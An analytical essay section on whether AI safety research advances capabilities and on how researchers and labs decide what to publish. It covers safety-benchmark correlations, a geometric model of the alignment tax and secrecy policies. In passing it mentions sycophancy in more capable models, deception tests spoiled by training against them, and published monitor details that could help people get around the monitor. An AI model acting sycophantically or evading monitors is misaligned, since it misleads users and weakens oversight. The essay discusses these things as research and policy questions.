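The same problem affects AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, an essay that tries to persuade policymakers in Washington that alignment research makes companies more competitive. It lists ten papers as evidence but doesn't count the projects that gained nothing. Ten successes would be a rate of 50% if there were 20 safety projects, but 0.5% if there were 2,000. AE Studio doesn't claim to have measured a rate, and grants that not every alignment technique will have a negative alignment tax.

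Some of the ten are also weak examples of a negative tax. One paper averages a model's weights from before and after RLHF, which preserves more of the model's original abilities and so reduces a positive tax. Another balances helpfulness, harmlessness and humour better than rival methods do, but these are goals of alignment training rather than side effects of it. A third steers models more precisely than earlier steering methods, which is weak evidence of a negative tax if prompting works better than steering.

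The other seven do improve answers or reasoning, mostly by having a model criticise or check solutions. In the most striking one, researchers trained models to criticise wrong solutions instead of imitating right ones. With 50,000 examples and about an hour of training, these models matched competitors that had needed 140 times as much training. AE Studio calls this an alignment-focused objective but offers no evidence that the researchers were working on safety. AE Studio also includes a method in which a model generates, recombines and refines its answers to planning problems, and describes this as "aligning the inference process itself". By that standard, almost any way of getting better answers from a model is alignment research, so alignment research has a negative tax by definition.

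AE Studio has also surveyed alignment researchers, and *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) draws on answers from about 125 of them. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that the researchers did not see capability and alignment research as mutually exclusive. They also generally rejected the idea that nobody should do alignment research that has some chance of advancing capabilities, and they overestimated their colleagues' hostility to capability work.

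A reader pointed out that both statements were extreme. "Some probability" could be one in a million, and "mutually exclusive" means no overlap at all. Someone could reject both statements whether they think safety work rarely or usually adds capability.

### Two of sixteen post-training techniques

Davidson and colleagues provide a better sample because they collected it for another purpose, to measure how much various techniques improve a model after its initial training. They aimed for a broadly representative set, and their summary has 16 entries. They did not record why each technique was developed, so counting the contributions of safety research requires a rule for deciding which entries qualify.

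A technique counts here if the people who introduced it developed it for alignment research. Two of the 16 entries (12.5%) qualify, InstructGPT and process supervision. A looser rule would add WebGPT, an OpenAI model that learned to answer questions with a web browser and cite its sources, because its developers also trained it on human comparisons and tested its truthfulness. That would make three entries, or 19%. The others include tool use, solved examples in the prompt, step-by-step reasoning, agents and cleaner training data.

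The label "safety research" is unreliable. *Safetywashing* argues that people often accept work as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher released it, even when it would be an ordinary capability paper with a different framing and author list. One could suspect this of process supervision, since the main experiment measured accuracy in mathematics.

There are also only sixteen entries, so even if they were a random sample of all post-training improvements, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 38%.

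There is a further difficulty, which is easy to miss. The count gives the share of improvements that came from safety research, not the share of safety research that produced improvements. Suppose safety projects made up a fraction $s$ of all the projects that might have produced an entry. The chance that a safety project produced one, relative to the chance for any other project, is then

$$\frac{2/14}{s/(1-s)}.$$

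If $s$ was 12.5%, the ratio is 1 and safety projects were no more likely than others to add capability. If $s$ was 2%, the ratio is 7. Nobody has a good figure for $s$, but alignment was a small field when people developed these techniques. The count is therefore some evidence against the view that safety research is unusually harmless. It could also reflect the circumstances of one company, since OpenAI's alignment researchers had access to some of the largest models.

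Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of about 8 from process supervision on a mathematics benchmark, and of more than 3,900 from InstructGPT. They got the second figure by multiplying the factors from two comparisons: supervised fine-tuning helped more than a 30-fold increase in model size, and reinforcement learning then helped more than a 130-fold increase. They warn that this figure is too optimistic, because it measures people's preferences, which are exactly what the training optimised. The factor of 30 also comes from supervised fine-tuning, which a company could have used without any alignment research.

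### How much of total progress could this explain?

Post-training is only one source of progress. For the initial training of language models, Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They could reconstruct a factor of about 3,360:

| Source | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with the Transformer | 352 |
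| Dividing compute better between model size and training text | 3.7 |
| Mixture of experts and smaller refinements | 2.6 |

Because the gains multiply, it is natural to divide the credit in proportion to their logarithms. By that measure, the first two rows account for 88% of the reconstructed progress, and neither came from safety research. Google researchers working on language introduced the Transformer, and the better division of compute, known as Chinchilla scaling, corrected an earlier rule.

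The gap between 3,360 and 22,000 is a factor of about 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that it could come from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, a long tail of small innovations or errors in their own extrapolation. Safety researchers' realistic share of the pretraining efficiency gain is close to zero. Even if they were responsible for the whole factor of 6.5, which is not plausible, their share of the 22,000-fold gain would be under a fifth on a log scale (ln 6.5 / ln 22,000 ≈ 19%).

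However, this calculation leaves out most of the expected contribution of safety research. Gundlach and colleagues note that instruction tuning and constitutional AI, in which a model learns from feedback based on written principles, make a model more useful without making pretraining more efficient. Their study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models. They cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although DeepSeek's reasoning gains came mainly from training on problems whose answers a program could check.

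A list of efficient algorithms also leaves out the decision to build larger models. Over roughly the same decade, growth in compute contributed about seven orders of magnitude, compared with four for algorithms. If Amodei and his colleagues scaled up language models partly to make RLHF work, safety research affected the larger of these two contributions.

A more direct way to measure influence might be to take every safety paper from a given year, follow the capability papers that cite it, and check which of their methods ended up in widely used models. Nobody appears to have published such a study. Researchers would have to read the papers carefully as well as count citations, because some citations reflect little influence and companies can adopt an idea without citing it. The H3 paper, for example, cites the induction-head paper, but the H3 layer added only 1% to a hybrid model's performance.

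### When a safety score is a capability score

*Safetywashing* uses much more data than any of these counts to study the related question of whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general capability. Its method has three steps.

1. Collect the scores of $m$ models on $b$ ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics in a table $B$, and rescale each benchmark to have the same mean and spread.
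2. Find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most, the first principal component $PC_1$. Each model's capability score is its position along that combination, $(B \cdot PC_1)_i$.
3. Rank the models by capability and by a safety benchmark, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.

A correlation of 100% means that the more capable model always gets the better safety score, and −100% means that it always gets the worse one. The main analysis covers 26 chat models from 2024 or earlier. Capability benchmarks correlate with each other at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capability at that level is hardly distinct from a capability test. The table gives some of the results, with every benchmark scored so that higher is safer.

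| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, for research on supervising strong models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −31.4% |
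| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on tests of a model's knowledge of morality or truth mostly rise with capability, but scores on tests of its behavior mostly don't, and some get worse as models improve. More capable models had more knowledge of weapons and were more likely to give users the answers they wanted to hear.

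Even the choice of formula can matter. The *Brier score*, a common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified, is the sum of two terms:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(a_c - c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[a_c(1-a_c)\big]}_{\text{refinement}},$$

where $c$ is the model's stated confidence and $a_c$ is how often it is right at that confidence. Take one model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and another that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24 (lower is better). The whole difference is accuracy. Across language models, the Brier score has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure based on the calibration error alone.

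These correlations compare different models, so they don't show how a safety technique changes a given model. A technique can improve a safety score that correlates with capability without improving capability itself. For example, context distillation slightly raised the largest models' scores on TruthfulQA but made models slightly worse at predicting the last word of a passage. Conversely, a method that reduces sycophancy might also improve a model's reasoning, even if sycophancy scores don't correlate with capability across models.

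*Safetywashing* gives a reason to doubt that this is a full defence of such benchmarks. It argues that researchers could hold the model fixed when they compare techniques, but that they tend to drop such norms once a benchmark becomes popular, because using a bigger model is an easy way to get a better score. That is a good reason to choose other benchmarks. But the study does not cover interpretability, because the field lacks established benchmarks, so it provides little evidence about most of the seven cases.

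### Reading a thin record

With so little systematic evidence, people have drawn very different conclusions from the same few examples.

Christiano thinks incidental gains from safety research are a small share of progress, partly because of diminishing returns. When many people are already trying to improve performance, one more idea adds less. A critic replied that most machine-learning researchers aren't trying to build general AI, so the relevant group is smaller than it looks, and that capability is easier to advance than alignment. Christiano answered that if capability is easy to advance, it is easy for everyone, so capability researchers contribute more too, not just safety researchers. The pretraining figures support Christiano's view that the overall share is small. The post-training count slightly supports his critic, because two of 16 is a lot for a small field.

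Interpretability alone seems to have led to fewer capability advances. One safety researcher put its effect on capability at practically zero and challenged others to name one major advance that it had decisively influenced. Someone suggested Hyena, the successor to H3, but Hyena now looks like a weaker example because attention turned out to be much better at recall.

A lack of capability gains may only mean that the tools were bad. Two alignment researchers who asked colleagues about the problem suspected that a tool's usefulness for capability is roughly proportional to its usefulness for safety. One of those colleagues had a demanding standard for useful understanding, which was being able to write a program by hand, with no training, that performs about as well as GPT-2. He thought anyone who could do that could probably also design far better models, because he saw little sign that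 current architectures, found mostly by poorly informed guesswork, are near the limit.

Progress since then is weak evidence against the proportionality claim. Interpretability tools have improved enough for Anthropic and Google to use them on production models, but the clearest benefits so far are cheaper monitoring and fewer false statements. When Goodfire used probes as rewards, its model's MMLU score fell by two points. The main prediction remains untested, though, because current tools are still nowhere near good enough for someone to rebuild GPT-2 by hand.

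Another researcher in the same discussion made nearly the opposite point, that more interpretable models usually perform worse. He had in mind techniques such as modularity, bottlenecks and training a network to keep concepts separate, and he allowed exceptions for model editing and some architectures. OpenAI's weight-sparse Transformers fit this view, since they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as comparable dense models. But MoE-X, the interpretable chess model, was as accurate as a dense model with the same number of active parameters. The two researchers' views are compatible, because one concerns models built to be interpretable and the other concerns insights into ordinary models, which people can use to build better models.

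Any count of techniques would miss some of safety work's influence on capability. In a related exchange, one participant argued that explanatory articles by interpretability researchers must make people better engineers, because so many course reading lists include them. Another thought that lecturers choose the articles because they are interesting and well presented. They discussed a bet on whether good engineers would include any such article among the ten most useful things to read.

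The average may not be very informative. If a few publications have most of the effect, as the two alignment researchers expect, then five harmless papers are weak evidence that a sixth will be harmless. RLHF fits that pattern, since none of the other six cases involved a large gain in the capability of leading models.

### Safety and capability as directions

*What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) proposes a way to predict the tax instead of counting examples. The paper assumes that safety and a given capability each correspond to a direction in a model's activations, as steering research suggests. It models safety training as shifting the activations by a vector $\delta$ whose length cannot exceed a budget $B$, which reflects the penalty for drifting from the starting model, as in RLHF. The gain in safety, $\Delta_S$, is how far $\delta$ moves the activations along the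 safety direction, and the change in capability, $\Delta_C$, is how far it moves them along the capability direction.

If the angle between the two directions is $\alpha$, the most safety that training can gain for a given change in capability is

$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C \cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\,\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}.$$

Young defines the *tax rate* $\tau$ as the squared length of the part of the safety direction that lies within the capability directions. With one capability, this is $\cos^2\alpha$. The table shows five angles with a budget of 1.

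| Angle | Capability change when training aims only for safety | Safety gain when capability must stay the same | Tax rate $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | +1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 60° | +0.50 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 120° | −0.50 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 180° | −1.00 | 0 | 1 |

At 90°, safety and capability are independent, so training for safety alone leaves capability unchanged. Such training also improves capability below 90°, which is a negative alignment tax, and reduces it above 90°.

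In the discussion, Young treats an angle near zero as the hardest case, in which every gain in safety lowers capability by nearly as much. But at 0° the formula reduces to $\Delta_S = \Delta_C$, so safety and capability rise together. It is at 180° that capability falls as safety rises. The tax rate is the same at both angles because squaring the cosine removes its sign. Using the theory to predict whether a technique will help or hurt capability therefore requires the cosine itself.

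The theory also predicts that part of the tax shrinks as models grow. In a space with $d$ dimensions, two unrelated directions overlap slightly by chance, so each unrelated capability adds about $1/d$ to the tax rate. A hundred of them would add about 2.4 percentage points in a model with 4,096 dimensions and 0.8 in one with 12,288. Overlap that comes from the tasks themselves would not shrink. Young expects the overlap to shrink for arithmetic and translation but not for chemistry and persuasive writing, because being good at those takes the same knowledge that makes them dangerous.

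If most overlaps were accidental, small gains in capability would be about as common as small losses, since a random angle is as likely to be below 90° as above it. But nobody has yet tested the theory's predictions. The theory covers only small changes and assumes that researchers have found the right safety direction. It also leaves out ordinary forgetting. Training has already tuned a model's parameters to its tasks, so a change made for an unrelated purpose is more likely to worsen performance than improve it.

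### Measured taxes

Researchers usually find that models trained specifically for safety lose some of their general abilities. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) observe that reinforcement learning for safety often has this effect. To prevent it, they remove from each training update the part that would affect the model's performance on general tasks. In Young's terms, this method belongs in the third column of the table because it gives up some of the possible safety gain to hold capability fixed.

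Niu and colleagues used only 40% of a public set of human safety labels and report better safety than existing methods, without sacrificing accuracy in mathematics, programming or following instructions. According to Young, the remaining loss was under 1% on most benchmarks and up to 2.67% on mathematics and coding. Young also cites a 2025 study by Huang and others in which safety training damaged reasoning more than other abilities, and work by Mou and others in which safety training with LoRA kept losses to about 1%.

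Safety work can make a model worse in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. *Safetywashing* found that chat models had 11.5% higher calibration error, on average, than the base models they came from. That comparison covers everything developers do to turn a base model into an assistant, so safety training may account for only part of the increase.

Measured capability losses of a percent or two are small next to InstructGPT's gain in usefulness, but they come from a different kind of training. Niu and colleagues trained models on safety labels, while most of InstructGPT's gain came from learning to do what customers asked.

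## Deciding what to publish

Most safety research seems to add little to the capability of leading models, but RLHF added a lot. Researchers often can't tell how much a new result will add, and they can't take it back once it is online. Safety researchers have therefore argued over whom to tell, and a few organisations have adopted written rules. Companies also keep results secret to protect their profits, which can be hard for outsiders to distinguish from withholding them for safety.

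### Matching the audience to the result

The two alignment researchers who asked colleagues about interpretability's effect on capability also made a proposal in 2023, *differential publishing*. The more a result could advance capability relative to alignment, the fewer people should see it at first. They described four audiences, from the smallest to the largest:

1. A few trusted people who receive a private document. Newcomers to the field are rarely among them.
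2. Readers of LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. Both are public, but an unusually large share of their readers care about alignment.
3. Readers of preprints, which academics count as research in a way that they don't count blog posts.
4. Readers of papers at a major machine-learning conference, most of whom want to improve performance.

The order is only approximate, because a forum post that spreads on social media can reach a very wide audience.

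The two researchers favoured publishing unless a result would advance capabilities more than alignment. Alignment is probably too hard for groups working in isolation, newcomers need to see existing work to build on it, and people check their findings more carefully when they expect others to read them. But most of the direct benefit of publishing comes from a small community working on similar problems, so a researcher should consider what a larger audience would add.

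They considered foundational insights into how networks work the riskiest to publish, since these can lead to new architectures or training methods. Detection methods such as probes carry less risk, and finding another example of a known kind of circuit carries very little. They told beginners not to worry, because a first project without a mentor is very unlikely to do much harm.

Publishing can also do harm without making any model more capable. Developers may spoil a published test for deception by training their models against it, which is why the two researchers suggested keeping some tests in reserve.

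### A network closed to outsiders

Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, wanted researchers to prepare for more secrecy. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would slow its growth. But he expected that if interpretability became good enough to matter, it would produce serious capability gains before it made AI safe, so he thought researchers would have to start working in private before then.

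Soares's preferred solution was a network of people from many organisations who share freely with one another and promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities. He added that keeping direct capability research private was much more important.

A large network has trouble keeping secrets. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) calculates that if each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. At 95% each it is 21%, and at 90% it is 4%. A network of 200 people, each 99% reliable, would have only a 13% chance of keeping every secret.

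One reader of Soares's post thought that only people who imagine interpretability as a theory that one great insight will complete would expect secrecy to do little harm. Interpretability also consists of software tools, which improve because thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix them. The reader would accept AI capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone who trained a model could then look inside it fairly easily. Another reader worried that if cautious researchers stop sharing their work, the fastest progress may come from people who share everything and assume that alignment will be solved without special effort.

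Others favor publishing because far fewer people work on interpretability than on capability, so a published interpretability result should speed up interpretability proportionally more. When asked whether they would publish a tool that explained an entire network, one defender of this view was unsure, because the main reason to publish is to speed up interpretability research, and such a tool would leave little of it to do. The case for publishing therefore weakens as interpretability research succeeds, which is close to what Soares had argued.

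### Choosing a different project

*Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* recommends interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's view that what people work on matters more than what they publish. If publishing a result would do more harm than good, he thinks the researcher should probably have chosen another project. Nanda fears that secrecy would paralyse a young field, and he would rather build a culture that values understanding models over making them score higher. Before publishing, he would ask whether the result directly helps a capability researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. He considers less direct effects too hard to trace.

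*Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* likewise argues that keeping research unpublished is useful only in niche cases, partly because secrets lose their value quickly. The exceptions include a researcher who learns something alarming halfway through a project, and an organisation close to building superintelligence, which may have more to hide. Otherwise, the essay argues, people should mostly avoid work they wouldn't want others to know about. It suggests asking whether other people would want to use the result, and whether they could use it for purposes unrelated to alignment.

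Like Conjecture, the essay questions whether one researcher's contribution is negligible because so many others work in the field. Perhaps 300,000 people work on AI, but only about 50 papers at a leading conference in 2022 dealt with robustness in deep learning, and few of those concerned the kind of robustness that very powerful systems would need. The essay's rough guess is that effectively about ten people are working on the same problem.

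Researchers can choose a safer project only if they can predict where it will lead. People studying very small Transformers had little reason to expect that their description of induction heads would help anyone design a replacement for attention.

### Two organisations that put secrecy in writing

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results private unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Soares explained the policy in MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* by comparing interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks an upper and a lower bound for every number, which guards against rounding errors but doesn't make calculations any faster. MIRI would gladly share an idea like that. It was less willing to share ideas like probability theory, which programmers can build an image classifier without thinking much about, but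 which was central to how researchers invented such classifiers.

MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about alignment. Soares couldn't predict which kind of idea this work would produce, so he favoured caution and possibly very long delays before publishing.

Soares also expected secrecy to help MIRI's researchers think. Some had been avoiding ideas whose effect on AI capabilities they hadn't yet considered, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Under the new policy, they could discuss an idea with colleagues and wait to consider its dangers until they wanted to tell outsiders. Soares acknowledged that the policy would make it harder to work with people elsewhere who cared about the same problems.

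Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios for *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that MIRI's decision to keep research private was useful, if only because others could learn from the consequences. Others have been able to learn little, because MIRI has since made policy and communication its main work and outsiders can't judge research they haven't seen.

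Conjecture wrote a more detailed policy, which classes each project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project, while members of named groups may know about a private one. Any new technical project that could conceivably improve capability should start as secret. Publishing private information requires agreement from everyone on the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Anyone who leaks information on purpose, including a senior leader, loses their job.

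The policy covers published techniques as well as new discoveries. Employees may not reveal that Conjecture uses a published technique to train networks faster, or even that it is interested in one, because this would draw attention to the technique.

A reader pointed out that the policy specifies who decides what to publish, but not how they should decide. It gives five examples, with no test for telling a dangerous idea from a harmless one.

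### When secrecy is also good for business

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The company now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. One researcher told the newspaper they could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer papers today, according to an excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

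The reported motive was commercial. Sherwood News's *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says researchers also told the newspaper that DeepMind had withheld work that made Google's models look weak or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. A developer may need time to fix a flaw that attackers could exploit, but safety doesn't justify hiding a model's poor performance. Despite the restrictions, DeepMind's interpretability researchers published their disappointing results with sparse autoencoders that year and their probes for Gemini the following year.

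Many AI companies rarely publish research papers. *More Than Half of AI Start-ups Have Never Published a Research Paper* (Xu, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a study by John Ioannidis and colleagues of 317 AI companies that had been worth over $1 billion. More than half had never played a leading role in a paper or preprint. OpenAI's papers received almost 40% of all the citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more papers that met the study's criteria. The study did not count blog posts and technical reports, which many AI companies prefer.

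One researcher quoted in the report said that drug companies can patent what they publish, while AI companies usually gain little from publishing. Another said that Google patented parts of the Transformer, but nobody paid Google for them.

OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published detailed work on monitoring, but neither reveals much about how it builds its strongest models. In November 2026, according to China National Radio's *Models Too Powerful to Release?* (2026), OpenAI released some internal figures on how well its models predict text and proposed them as a reference for common safety standards. Rivals can use such figures to judge how advanced OpenAI's models are, but not to learn how to match them.

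In the same report, an Anthropic spokesperson says that keeping a model inside the company doesn't ensure that it is safe. Keeping research inside the company doesn't ensure safety either. A company that uses an unpublished training method on its next model still advances capability, whereas MIRI could leave its ideas unused.

Tom McGrath, chief scientist at Goodfire, the company that used probes as rewards, said in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that Goodfire withholds some work for commercial reasons and some for safety, to keep "a line of retreat". If a company published every step of a promising line of research and then found the last step dangerous, others could take that step themselves. McGrath had hesitated to mention safety because he expected some listeners to roll their eyes.

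Goodfire published its method for reducing hallucinations in detail, but has been less open about other techniques. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a model learning from sums explained in pirate slang. It mentions algorithms that would let the model learn the arithmetic without the slang, but doesn't explain how they work.

When a company withholds a method, its willingness to share it with a rival's safety team may help show why. A company mainly worried about spreading capability has some reason to share the method under a binding promise to use it only for safety, and much more reason than a company protecting its lead.

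Critics complain that secrecy about safety research leaves other laboratories less safe. If one company finds a cheap way to catch a model's deception and tells nobody, its competitors will keep releasing models without it, and a dangerous model from any of them could harm everyone. In one discussion, a participant replied that much of the safety work in laboratories concerns *scalable oversight*, ways to supervise models on tasks that people can't easily judge. This work is also useful for capability, so companies probably won't want to publish it by default. Someone else suggested that a trusted intermediary could decide which details were safe to share.

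The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed the opposite extreme from MIRI's policy. Under the proposal, which Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice*, the United States and China would regulate advanced AI together. Everyone could see roughly anything that one AI researcher could see, and anyone could run the same experiments. Governments could then spot dangerous research and agree to ban it. Without the power to ban it, the same openness would give every developer immediate access to every capability advance.

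### A rule for weighing the arguments

A researcher who sees some truth in all these arguments still has to weigh them against each other. One simple rule is to publish a result if $V$ is greater than zero, where

$$V = b\,u_S\,T_S \;-\; g\,u_C\,T_C.$$

The second term, $g \times u_C \times T_C$, is the downside of publishing. The capability gain, $g$, is the number of months of ordinary progress that the result is worth to a leading developer. The share of leading developers who would use the result to gain capability is $u_C$, and the counterfactual delay in months is $T_C$. If a result puts half of leading developers two months ahead for a year, the downside is 2 × 0.5 × 12 = 12 points.

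The first term is the benefit, where $u_S$ is the share of leading developers who would use the result for safety and $T_S$ is how many months earlier they would get it. The safety benefit, $b$, is in the same unit as $g$, and is the largest number of months of faster AI progress that one would accept in return for every leading developer having the safety improvement. People who think advanced AI is very dangerous, and that the technique would greatly reduce the danger, will choose a high $b$.

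The table applies the rule to three results. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Induction heads | Cheap monitoring probe | Reward-modelling method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety benefit, $b$ (months) | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Share using it for safety, $u_S$ | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Delay for safety, $T_S$ (months) | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| **Benefit** | **6.0** | **7.2** | **32.4** |
| Capability gain, $g$ (months) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 |
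| Share using it for capability, $u_C$ | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Delay for capability, $T_C$ (months) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| **Cost** | **0.4** | **0.7** | **21.6** |
| **$V$** | **+5.6** | **+6.5** | **+10.8** |

On these numbers, publishing is right in all three cases, but different inputs could change the verdict.

For induction heads, the capability gain $g$ is the important input. The table sets it low because the H3 layer added so little. With the other inputs unchanged, publishing becomes a mistake once $g$ exceeds about 1.7 months. If the discovery had led directly to an architecture worth six months of progress, $V$ would have been −15.6.

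Nobody could have known the size of the gain when the paper came out, so the researchers would have had to estimate probabilities. If they had given a six-month gain a 10% chance and the small gain a 90% chance, the expected gain would have been 0.69 months and $V$ would have been +3.5, so publishing would still have been the better choice. Withholding the paper would have been better only if the chance of a six-month gain was above about 27%.

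The developers of a monitoring probe know beforehand that it will hardly affect capability. The small gain in the table comes from making a safe release cheaper. The benefit is less certain, because a published description could help people get around the monitor. With these numbers, $b$ would have to fall from 1 to below 0.1 to change the verdict. The company can test this risk before publishing by giving the description to some of the people it pays to attack the system and checking whether they succeed more often than those who haven't read it.

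With a reward-modelling method, such as the one behind RLHF, the same training makes a model more useful and better behaved. Developers who adopt it for one purpose get the other as well. Both shares are therefore 0.9, both delays are the same number $T$, and the rule reduces to

$$V = 0.9\,T\,(b - g).$$

Across the disputed range of delays for RLHF, $V$ rises from +2.7 at three months to +32.4 at three years. The length of the delay changes the size of $V$ but not its sign, so it can't turn a good decision into a bad one. Halving $b$ does make the sign negative, with $V$ falling to −5.4 at a delay of 12 months.

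The delay can change the decision if the two effects last for different lengths of time. For example, the investment and rivalry that Habryka blamed on ChatGPT could continue after someone else would have found the method. If the capability effect lasted 24 months and the safety effect only 12, $V$ would be −10.8.

OpenAI's researchers could have foreseen that companies would want a way to make models do what customers ask. They could not have known how much the method would reduce the danger from much more powerful systems, and people still disagree about that. The reduction in danger is the most important factor in deciding whether to publish this kind of research, but it is also the hardest to measure.

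### Between publishing and silence

The rule can also compare ways of releasing a result, because each changes the shares and delays.

*Delay* helps most when others will soon discover the capability use but not the safety use. In the induction-head example, the capability gain would have arrived anyway after 12 months and the safety benefit after 24. Waiting 12 months therefore avoids all the harm from the capability gain and keeps half the safety benefit, for a $V$ of +3.0. That is far better than the −15.6 from publishing at once if the discovery turns out to be worth six months of progress. But if the chance of that is only 10%, publishing at once has an expected value of +3.5, which is slightly better than delaying.

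Waiting to publish can also help researchers learn what an insight leads to, and Soares favoured waiting partly for this reason. But they will learn this only if somebody looks for capability uses, which is capability research.

*Withholding the recipe* means describing a result without releasing the code, training data or finished model. This works best when the details are hard to reproduce. For instance, a company could publish the formula for a weapons probe but keep its labelled examples of dangerous conversations private. Withholding offers little protection when a short description is enough to convey the idea. The host of *The Cognitive Revolution* remarked that some AI secrets would fit into about three sentences and are worth tens of millions of dollars.

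Withholding also makes errors harder to find. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, told Xu that the choice between a journal and a blog matters less than whether outsiders get enough code, data or model weights to check the work.

*Sharing among laboratories* is meant to spread the safety use without the capability use. Suppose the induction-head discovery is worth six months of progress, and the researchers tell only 30 people, each with a 99% chance of keeping quiet. The chance of a leak is 26%, so the expected harm falls from 21.6 points to 5.6. If the share of developers who use the discovery for safety falls to 0.3, the benefit is 3.6 and $V$ is −2.0, which is much better than publishing but still worse than telling nobody.

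The calculation also holds only if none of the 30 uses the discovery to improve their own employer's models. They may find that promise harder to keep than a promise of secrecy. One researcher who wanted closer cooperation suggested setting up non-disclosure agreements early, even ones based only on honour, so that nobody would have to negotiate them in a hurry after an important discovery.

*Outside review* addresses a problem Conjecture raised in its argument against accelerating AI. Any single group can advance capability without asking the others, so such advances will happen more often than they should. Suppose five groups independently make the same dangerous discovery, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If all five instead send the question to one reviewer who is just as likely to misjudge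 it, the chance of a mistaken release is 20%.

Conjecture was still looking for reviewers when it released its policy, and had considered Christiano and Yudkowsky, among others. Outside reviewers have less to gain from keeping a commercial secret than the colleagues whom DeepMind's researchers reportedly have to persuade.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI recently combined several of these options. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The government issued its own warning three days before the joint statement.

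OpenAI and Anthropic will not publish their methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*) and are restricting access to the research (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). The public learned that the cryptographic weaknesses exist and that the remedy is to move to newer standards based on different mathematics. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

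This resembles the way security researchers report a software flaw to its maker before announcing it. That practice is a less useful model for safety research that also improves capability. People can protect themselves from a code-breaking method without knowing how it works. For example, a bank can replace its encryption after reading a one-page warning. But a developer needs the details of a new way of supervising models to benefit from it, including whatever makes it useful for capability.

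The need for secrecy about the cryptography also largely ends once organisations have switched to new encryption, because the methods will then threaten little except messages that someone recorded earlier. No similar switch would make a more efficient way of training AI harmless. Withholding it helps only if safety research catches up in the meantime, or if someone else publishes it first.

Independent discovery also affects the two decisions differently. Two laboratories found cryptographic weaknesses within months of each other, and they point out in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. An attacker might therefore find the weaknesses soon, which is a reason to warn people quickly. When a safety technique also improves capability, publishing it does less harm if others are likely to find it soon, because the capability gain would have arrived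 soon anyway.
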